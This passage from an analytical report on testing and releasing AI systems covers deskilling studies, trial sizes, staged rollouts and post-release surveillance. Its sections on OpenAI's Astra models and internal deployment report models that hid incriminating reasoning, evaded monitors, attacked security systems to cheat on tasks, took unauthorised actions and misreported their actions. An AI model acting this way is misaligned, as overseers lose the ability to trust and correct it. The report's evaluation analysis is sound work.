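*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two related measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This criticism is only partly convincing, because the number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and a larger study might have confirmed that fall. But the number of advanced growths, which matter most to patients, hardly changed.

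In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation of the study by Budzyń and his co-authors. They suggested that when a tool reliably does one part of a job, doctors may practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

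A newer and larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and 30.0% after they stopped using it. For the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. A rough calculation from the counts puts the change for these six between a fall of 5 percentage points and a rise of 3, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is possible.

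Both studies could be right if unaided skill dips while doctors use AI and recovers afterward, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Some of the Norwegian doctors were also inexperienced, so ordinary practice during the study could have hidden a loss of skill.

A hospital could get a clearer answer by giving the tool to its teams in random order. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this "stepped-wedge" design, in which every team eventually gets the tool and researchers compare the teams that have it with those still waiting.

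In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose also taking the tool away from some people at random times. In their design, some participants always have the tool, some never do, some start late and some stop early. Researchers can then measure lost skill by comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. They can also compare long-term users with first-time users to see how the tool's effect changes with habit. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over repeated use.

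Short experiments on other skills have produced mixed results. In one part of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for reading exercises solved 76% of problems after losing access to it, while people who had worked alone solved 89%. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and people with less education did modestly better afterwards.

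*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews evidence of both harm and benefit. In one experiment with 120 people, those who studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied by traditional means. In another with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when it was taken away. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have done better because they were more motivated.

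How well people perform with AI is a misleading proxy for their skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's performance with AI was consistently better than their performance alone afterwards.

### How many people a trial of Harm B needs

Suppose the chance of a crisis in a year is p₁ without memory and p₂ with it. The number of people a trial needs in each group is

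n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, whether the trial wrongly suggests harm or benefit. As in the formula for driverless cars, 0.842 stands for an 80% chance of detection. For Harm B, p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0012, so

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001199) / 0.0002² ≈ 431,000

The trial would have about 431 crises in the group without memory and 517 in the group with it.

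That figure assumes that memory has its effect for a full year. The effect begins after six months, so the trial has to last 18 months. The table shows what happens under other conditions.

| What the trial compares | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 and 12 crises per 10,000, in the year after the six-month mark | 431,000 |
| The same, if one in five people in the memory group switches it off | 662,000 |
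| The same rates, but the trial ends after 12 months and counts only the last six | 863,000 |
| The same rates, but the trial counts all crises in the first 12 months | 1.65 million |
| A doubling, from 10 to 20, in the year after the six-month mark | 23,500 |
| 10 and 50, if all the harm falls on a known 5% of users | 2,900 |

Counting crises from the first day makes the trial much less efficient, because memory has no effect on crises in the first six months, and including them obscures the later difference. Participants could also realistically not keep to their assigned condition. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 19% of the people who finished the two-week break had used AI during it.

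Two groups of 431,000 people are less than 1% of the hypothetical chatbot's users, so the company could find enough people. Finding out about their crises would be harder. If the company learned of only half the crises in each group, it would need about twice as many people.

The trial would also cause about 86 extra crises, so participants would have to know about the possible risk and agree to it. An independent board could stop the trial early, as in Merck's rotavirus study. Releasing memory to everyone without a trial would cause about 20,000 extra crises a year.

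### Holdout groups

If the company isn't willing to wait 18 months, it can release memory to everyone except a randomly chosen holdout group. Internet companies have run related experiments for years. Wang and Baiocchi cite a 2015 method by Hohnhold and colleagues, who staggered users' start dates to measure how repeated exposure changed their response to online advertisements.

A holdout group can be fairly small because everyone else serves as the comparison. Holding out about 196,000 people, or 0.2% of the chatbot's users, would give the company an 80% chance of detecting Harm B in the year after the six-month mark. Holding out a million people would give it the same chance about ten weeks after that mark. By then memory would have caused roughly 4,000 extra crises, about a fifth of the full year's total.

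The company can use the holdout group to decide whether to withdraw or change the feature, though not to make the original decision to release it. The group has to be created at launch, because once everyone has used memory for a year, the company can only study what happens when it takes memory away, and some effects of using memory may not reverse.

The study also has to keep each person in the same group throughout. If it switched memory on and off for each user from day to day, the effects of days with memory would carry over into days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a similar problem in trials of AI for colonoscopy. If using AI makes doctors worse at unaided examinations, the unaided comparison group does worse and the AI's benefit looks larger than it is.

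Even in a stable group without memory, some people will use a competitor's chatbot that has it, which hides part of the harm. A chatbot with memory may also recognise crises better, because it can connect hints from several conversations. If the company counted crises from its own logs, memory could then appear to cause crises that it only helped to detect. Counting them from hospital records would make the comparison between the groups fairer.

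### If the model changes before the study ends

A developer could reasonably object that the results of an 18-month trial will apply only to models nobody uses any more. If the company releases a new model every six months, the trial will cover three such models. The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues used models that are already far behind the current ones.

The company can avoid much of this problem by randomising the feature instead of the model. Both groups get each new model on the same day, but only one group has memory. Any reliable difference between the groups is then the effect of memory, averaged over three models. This average may hide an unusually harmful effect with one of the models, but it is more useful for deciding about the fourth model than a four-week test of the third, which could not have detected Harm B.

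Findings about a trait such as flattery or warmth are the most likely to carry over to new models, because a company can measure the trait in each one. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. They used the same scale as for their own five versions of a Llama model, where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year. Attachment peaked at 0.5, so a developer whose new model scored 0.5 would have a specific reason to worry about attachment before running a new trial.

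That prediction still needs checking, because nobody has shown that people respond to a much more capable model as they do to an older one with the same warmth score. A short trial could check whether attachment to the new model in the first four weeks matches the earlier results. If it does, the company has some grounds for relying on the older long-term findings.

Findings about memory carry over less well to later models, because "memory" can mean very different features. The chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial could draw on a month of short conversations. A later model might draw on years of messages, notice patterns and bring up old troubles unprompted. An absence of harm from the first kind of memory is weak evidence that the second is safe, but a proven harm would be a good reason to run a new trial before extending the feature.

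Exact rates are the results least likely to hold in a new setting. An increase from 10 to 12 crises per 10,000 depends on the model, but also on who uses the chatbot, how long they use it and what other help they have. Skill loss depends on how often the tool is right and which parts of the job it takes over, so a company can't apply the 6-point drop in the Polish study to a tool for lawyers or programmers.

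The objection is correct for a fault found in only one version. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within a week, and only short tests and attentive testers could have prevented its release, because no long trial could have finished in time. But a user may keep a chatbot's memory through several changes of model, and its effects on that user can continue to build up.

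## Releasing in stages

A company that cannot learn everything before release can limit how many people it exposes while it learns. In a staged release, it gives access to successively larger or less supervised groups and decides after each stage whether to continue, as drug companies do between trial phases. This can work well for Harm A, the invented dangerous reply that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Stages of a few weeks do not help with Harm B, the rise in mental-health crises after six months of use, however many people take part.

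### Designing a stage

For each stage, the company chooses who gets access, how many people, for how long and under what supervision. Staff and vetted professionals are easy to supervise and quick to report faults, but a random sample of users is a better guide to what will happen at full scale. Under the closest supervision, a person approves each of the AI's actions before it takes effect. Reviewing actions afterwards takes less work, and reviewing only a sample takes even less, but both let some harm through.

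The company also has to decide what evidence would justify moving to the next stage and what would halt the release. It should decide this before the stage begins, because a company with a launch date and a marketing budget will find reasons to accept a borderline result.

Four weeks is a realistic length for a stage. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025.

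The table shows what the company could learn about the hypothetical memory feature from four-week stages, assuming each person has five conversations a week and the company recognises every dangerous reply.

| People with memory | Conversations | Expected cases of Harm A | Limit after a clean result | Extra crises from Harm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 staff | 20,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 6,700 | 0 |
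| 10,000 volunteers | 200,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 67,000 | 0 |
| 1 million random users | 20 million | 2 | 1 in 6.7 million | 0 |
| All 100 million users | 2 billion | 200 | 1 in 670 million | 0 |

There is a 98% chance that none of the 10,000 volunteers will get a dangerous reply, and that clean result would show only that the rate is below 150 times that of Harm A. This stage is still worth running because it catches common faults with little effort. With a million users, the chance of at least one dangerous reply rises to 86%. But the replies go to real people, so the stage would cause about two dangerous replies and might reveal them. If the grader misses one in five dangerous replies, the chance of finding any falls to about 80%.

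### Equal person-time, unequal evidence

A million people using memory for four weeks and 77,000 people using it for a year both add up to about 77,000 person-years. If memory raised the risk of a crisis by a constant amount from the first day, the two designs would give equal evidence, with about 15 extra crises in each.

Harm B's risk is not constant. If N people use the feature for T years, the harm begins after L years, and it then adds r cases per person per year, the expected number of extra cases is

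N × (T − L) × r

when T is greater than L, and zero otherwise. With L at half a year and r at 2 in 10,000, the million people have no extra crises in four weeks. The 77,000 have about eight in a year.

Person-time can also mislead in the opposite direction, because some harms occur mainly when people first use a feature. For example, a new user may misunderstand what the chatbot remembers and reveal a secret to someone who shares the account. A million new users would provide far more evidence about that harm than 77,000 people who grow used to the feature over a year. Person-time is a fair measure for Harm A, because each conversation carries the same risk no matter how many the user has already had.

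A company worried about Harm B should therefore decide when to open the last stage by how long people have used memory, as well as how many have used it. Suppose it gives memory to a random million users, holds the release there for a year, and compares them with a random million users without it. In the second half of the year, it would expect about 600 crises with memory and 500 without, and would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting the difference. The stage would cause about 100 extra crises. If the company instead released memory to everyone except a holdout group, it would have an answer a few months sooner, but the release would cause about 4,000 extra crises.

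### When to stop

During a stage, staff will look at the results every day or every week, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless product. If analysts repeat it as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five looks and about 19% with ten. Stopping early because the results look good creates the opposite risk, that analysts will miss a real harm. To deal with this, Merck set the limits for its rotavirus trial in advance, so that the board could check every case as it arrived.

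Rules of this kind are called sequential stopping rules. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a simple one during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to judge munitions with as few trials as possible. The company chooses a rate it would tolerate and a higher rate it would not. After each new result, it calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at the higher rate than at the lower one. The release stops if this ratio becomes very large, moves to the next stage if it becomes very small, and otherwise continues at the same size.

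For the chatbot, the tolerable rate from the earlier example is one in 26 million conversations, and Harm A's rate of one in 10 million is 2.6 times as high. After M million conversations with k dangerous replies, the ratio is

2.6^k × e^(−0.0615 × M)

Each dangerous reply multiplies the ratio by 2.6, and each million conversations reduces it by about 6%, because the two rates differ by 0.0615 events per million conversations. Stopping when the ratio reaches 19 and opening the next stage when it falls to 1/19 keeps the chance of each mistake to about 5%.

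Under this rule, four dangerous replies in the first 14 million conversations would stop the release, as would five in the first 30 million. With no dangerous replies, the company could widen access after 48 million conversations. One dangerous reply would raise that to 63 million, and two would raise it to 79 million. A million users hold 5 million conversations a week, so the company would have to wait almost ten weeks even with no dangerous replies. If the chatbot has Harm A, the rule would typically stop the release after about four months and eight or nine dangerous replies, compared with 50 dangerous replies every week at full scale.

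A company could instead pause at the first dangerous reply. This is reasonable if a pause causes little disruption and one failure could be catastrophic, but a chatbot that gives dangerous replies at exactly the tolerable rate would have a 54% chance of triggering a pause within 20 million conversations.

No rule that counts crises can stop Harm B in time if the release widens too quickly. Suppose the company expands from a million users to 100 million after eight weeks. The first extra crises appear in week 26, after the other 99 million people have used memory for 18 weeks. If the damage is under way by then, switching off the feature may not prevent all the later crises.

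### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam. It released the other three over the next nine months, ending in November with the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

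That was weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded. The delay also gave OpenAI less control than it had hoped. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Companies have since staged access to models that stay on their own computers. In 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, to selected organisations. It had withheld Mythos from the public for at least four months when *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared. In June, Anthropic released a safer version more widely, and one of its managers said the company had been "deliberately more conservative" with that launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

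Anthropic still separates general access from access by application. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Releasing a model to vetted users first gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. But this stage reveals little about misuse, because the company has tried to exclude the people most likely to attempt it. Seeing little misuse among security firms is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards will work after public release.

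### The release of GPT-6 Astra and the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" class for cybersecurity. The company slowed development, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and expanded its testing. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was in the Critical class and that its safeguards were strong enough for release.

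The evidence for that decision came from tests comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to break its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Other tests gave the models a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. OpenAI based these tests on an incident in which its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

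Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave businesses access first, on September 3, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme, came first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to start with an even smaller group of testers. OpenAI's automatic monitoring also ran whenever Astra used tools and could stop a task that appeared unauthorised.

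The release was careful in several respects, but OpenAI's September 1 announcement gave only the order of the groups, not how long the first stage would last or what result would prevent the next. The monitoring also had a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

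OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before it reached any customer. The company announced the decision on September 28, ahead of a launch planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

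Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while Zeff called it a cancellation. Later events support Zeff's description. OpenAI's next Astra model was GPT-6.2, released on November 17. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. Paying users could use GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day, 50 days after the halt.

Some early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops or stopped work too soon. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers' results, good and bad, came from a version the public never used.

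Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. A company therefore needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Barez welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight of such decisions, which are otherwise left to the company.

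### Learner plates for medical AI

Medical schemes tend to define the supervision at each stage more precisely. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. A physician then reviews each decision afterwards until the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample after that.

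By the rule of three, 100 error-free cases exclude only error rates above 3%, and 500 exclude only those above 0.6%. An AI that makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions has a 61% chance of making none in 500. These limits are tolerable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. They also cover only mistakes that a physician can recognise from the record, so a review of the prescription would miss a reaction that develops after two months of treatment.

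In September 2026, a British commission recommended similar staged authorisations for medical AI in general. New models would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation after proving safe in real use, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. The commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a product's working life, because an AI system can change after approval.

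The idea is sound, but its value will depend on details such as how many patients a model must treat before its early restrictions are lifted. The government has not yet responded to the recommendations.

In December 2025, the US FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO. Selected manufacturers of digital health devices can offer them to certain Medicare patients before obtaining the usual authorisation, if they collect and report data on how the patients fare. The pilot is not specific to generative AI. Like accelerated approval for drugs, it depends on companies delivering the data afterwards.

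### Stages inside the company

A developer's staff usually use a new model before the public does. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore argues that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before the public launch. Employees could misuse the model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, and thieves could steal its weights even if nobody is using it.

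A case from July 2026 shows why limited internal use can be valuable. OpenAI gave some staff a model that could work on a problem for long periods, and monitored it. The model took actions that users had not authorised and earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI halted access, studied the failures, added tests and then restored limited access, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. By the time of Astra, the company required models to pass an alignment evaluation before any internal use.

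In November 2026, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a minimum period of testing before staff can use a model for anything else. It would work as follows:

1. The developer saves a version of the model and files its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. This prevents the developer from testing one version and using another.
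2. For a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first and later up to 90, staff can use that version only for safety testing. The developer can go on training the model in the meantime.
3. The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
4. In an emergency, such as an attack that only the new model can counter, the auditor can allow early use of one named version for that purpose.

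The proposal would let training continue, partly because stopping it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The length of the wait is harder to settle. Ten days is long enough to run many millions of short conversations but too short for a single two-week task. annawang expects the wait to grow as models develop problems that take longer to appear, including problems with memory. Even a 90-day wait would cover only half of Harm B's latency.

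Companies also have to keep records long enough to trace problems that appear late. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey on internal use, listed keeping logs for at least 30 days as one safeguard. A company that deleted its logs on day 31 could not trace a problem it noticed in the sixth month.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period for a different reason, to slow the use of AI models to build better ones. The proposal is one of his five principles for legislation. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

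A waiting period could delay AI progress by more or less than its own length, because researchers would keep working with the last model to complete its wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both papers use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

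Some critics would reverse the order of the stages. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants companies to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. On this view, building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model, so a model whose monitors are too weak for public use should not be used for that either. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, also wants to restrict internal research to publicly released models. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index for much of 2026.

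Public use would produce more evidence about rare failures. In 90 days, the invented chatbot would hold about 6.4 billion conversations, enough for about 640 cases of Harm A. Patel is also right that a model's tendency to deceive is at least as worrying inside a company as outside. But the public includes people who want to build weapons or rob banks, while a company can vet its staff and watch them closely, so a model could be safe enough for 100 supervised researchers but too dangerous for a billion people.

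### Early users, delay and rivals

People who join a trial early tend to be curious, confident with technology and able to pay. Suppose all of Harm B falls on a vulnerable 5% of users, but vulnerable people make up only 1% of the early group. The increase in crises in the early group would then be a fifth of the increase among all users, and a study would need more than 20 times as many people to detect it. The company can avoid this by choosing users at random for the later stages, or by recruiting a larger share of vulnerable people, with their consent and extra support.

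Delay can also do harm. If memory prevented two crises per 10,000 users a year instead of causing them, holding it back from everyone would leave about 20,000 crises a year unprevented. So a company should not assume that waiting is safe, and long stages make most sense when there is a specific reason to suspect a late harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that holding back only the public release is risky if the company continues to develop and use the model internally, because outsiders then know less about what the most capable systems can do.

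Companies also worry that their rivals will not wait. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran its controls, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. In August, while OpenAI was slowing Astra, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its stated safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

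The argument is weaker for short stages than for long ones. OpenAI had a new Astra model on sale 50 days after it halted GPT-6.1, and a stage of four or ten weeks is unlikely to decide which company leads the industry. Waiting a year for evidence on Harm B is a much greater sacrifice, and few companies will make it alone. But a company can hold back one feature for a year and keep releasing new models, so it need not fall behind in everything else.

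Staging helps least when a company releases a model's weights. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open model for more safety tests and wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The developer can first offer the same model as a hosted service, pass it through every stage there, and publish the weights last. That would reveal many accidental failures, but it would not show what people can do after they retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the developer has to test this itself before publishing.

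## Watching for harm after release and tracing its cause

A capability that has passed every stage of its release may still cause harm. Once it is in general use, the public produces more evidence in a week than the company's tests did in months, but the company can use that evidence only if it has kept the right records. Drug regulators use the term post-market surveillance for the systematic collection of evidence about harm after a product's release. The company has to do much of the preparation for this before launch.

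### Records to start before launch

Suppose the invented company gives memory to all 100 million users on the same day, and a year later starts to worry about mental-health crises. It would then need four things that it can't properly rebuild:

- *A baseline.* The company needs to know how often its users had crises before they had memory. It could ask users to recall the previous year, but people remember such things badly, and those who fared worst may have left or died.
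- *Exposure records.* For each user, it needs the date when memory began, whether the user switched it off, and how much they used it. Without these dates, nobody can tell which crises came after the six-month mark.
- *Version logs.* It needs to know which model and which memory system produced each reply, because both may change at about the same time, as they did at OpenAI in April 2025.
- *A comparison group.* After a universal launch, the only users without memory are those who turned it off, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that affect their mental health.

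The company should also write down in advance what result it would count as evidence of harm. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both analyses used the same data but different definitions of fairness, and nobody had agreed on one beforehand.

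Few organisations seem to prepare this well. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used. A developer without a written plan may still be watching its product, but it is less likely to have saved a baseline.

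### Reports and the two-by-two table

Drug surveillance starts with spontaneous reports. A doctor, patient or company suspects that a drug caused a problem and reports it to a database, such as the FDA's FAERS or the World Health Organization's VigiBase. Spontaneous reporting is cheap, covers every drug on sale, and can pick up a harm that nobody predicted. But Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, list serious weaknesses. Many harms go unreported, and the databases contain little information on how many people took each drug and no data on people who took none.

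Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports. Suppose several chatbot companies shared a similar database, and it had received 21,000 reports (all the numbers are invented):

| | Chatbot with memory | Other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a mental-health crisis | 30 | 200 |
| Reports of any other problem | 970 | 19,800 |

If crises had no connection with the type of chatbot, the top left cell should contain about 230 × 1,000/21,000 ≈ 11 reports. It contains 30. The reporting odds ratio expresses the excess as a single number:

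ROR = (30/200) / (970/19,800) ≈ 3.1

To see whether chance could explain it, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval. With a, b, c and d for the four cells, it runs between the two values of

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which here gives 2.1 to 4.5. (Tan and colleagues print minus signs before two of the fractions, but the standard formula adds all four.) The whole interval lies above 1, so analysts would call this a signal, a reason to investigate further.

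A signal is not an estimate of risk. If newspapers run a story linking memory features to mental illness, users of that chatbot may become three times as likely to report a crisis, which would produce the same table even if the feature were harmless. The ratio can also rise without any change in crises. If the company fixed a billing fault and the 970 other reports fell by half, the ratio would double to 6.1.

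Analysts also check thousands of drugs against thousands of problems. Among 1,000 pairings with no real connection, about 25 will have an interval entirely above 1 by chance. Newer methods reduce these false signals, and some also give a range of plausible values for each pairing. A range is more useful than a yes-or-no result because intervals of 1.05 to 4.95 and 1.45 to 1.65 both count as signals but justify very different degrees of confidence.

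Harm B would probably produce no signal. If reporting were even, a 20% increase would give about 12 crisis reports where 10 were expected, a ratio of 1.2 with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.2. The database would need more than ten times as many reports before the interval excluded 1. Spontaneous reports work best for harms that are normally rare, such as the bowel obstruction that followed RotaShield.

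### AI incident databases

The nearest public equivalent in AI is the incident database. Volunteers and researchers collect accounts of harm, mostly from news stories, and sort them by product and type. These collections show what can go wrong and give developers examples to test against.

Incident counts are a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. The yearly count in Stanford's AI Index rose by a factor of 2.4 between 2023 and 2025, but wider use could explain much of the increase, and more press attention some of the rest. The number of American adults using ChatGPT roughly doubled between mid-2023 and mid-2025, according to Pew figures in a court petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Williams and Scurrell nevertheless consider the counts severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet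 and the law requires them to report only grave incidents.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use driverless cars to explain why such counts can't rank products. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, which helps them spot dangerous faults. But some reports are incomplete, several may describe one crash, and a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. California also published how many times test cars disengaged, meaning the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Companies tested on different roads and in different ways, so a company could have a low count because it tested on easy streets.

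The same problem would arise with chatbots. If one chatbot has 500 million users and 50 recorded incidents, and another has 20 million users and ten incidents, the first has five times as many incidents but a fifth as many per user. Even these rates are comparable only if people use the two products for similar purposes and journalists pay them equal attention. Lin and colleagues want anyone who compares deployed systems to state the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, the data collection method and the comparison group. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, because the company usually has the best exposure data and also a stake in the result.

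Slow harms fit poorly in an incident database. An entry needs an event, a date and a product that somebody blames. A death after months of disturbing conversations may be recorded, because a family finds the messages and a reporter writes about them. But most of Harm B's extra crises would look like ordinary illness to everyone involved.

### Estimates of users in crisis

A chatbot company can look directly in its conversations for signs of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. The last column applies these estimates to the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported that August.

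| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | About 1 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 1 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. The numbers are large enough to justify serious work on how the chatbot responds, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. Many people have psychotic or suicidal episodes without using a chatbot, and someone in distress may turn to one because it is available at any hour. To estimate an effect, OpenAI would need the rate of such distress among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or among its users before they started.

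The estimates are also fragile. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that its detection system misses fewer real cases, and the false alarms can inflate the estimates. For example, if 700 of a million users were in crisis, a detector that caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users (error rates invented for illustration) would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The company would then report a rate more than twice the true one. OpenAI warns that its definitions and methods will change, so later figures may not be comparable.

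In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. This is encouraging, but it measures the model's replies and doesn't show whether fewer users came to harm. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a related estimate from 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found a severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Mild and severe cases together had become more common over the previous year, but the researchers could not establish why. Again, they measured the content of the conversations, not what happened to users afterwards.

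Weekly monitoring of this kind would miss Harm B. Two extra crises per 10,000 users a year, each visible in the user's messages for one week, would raise the weekly figure only from 0.07% to about 0.0704% of users.

### From a signal to a study

When a drug produces a safety signal, researchers look for data on both exposure and outcomes. The FDA's Sentinel system uses health insurance claims, which record who received a drug and who later needed treatment. Yih and colleagues used such records to measure the small risk from RotaTeq.

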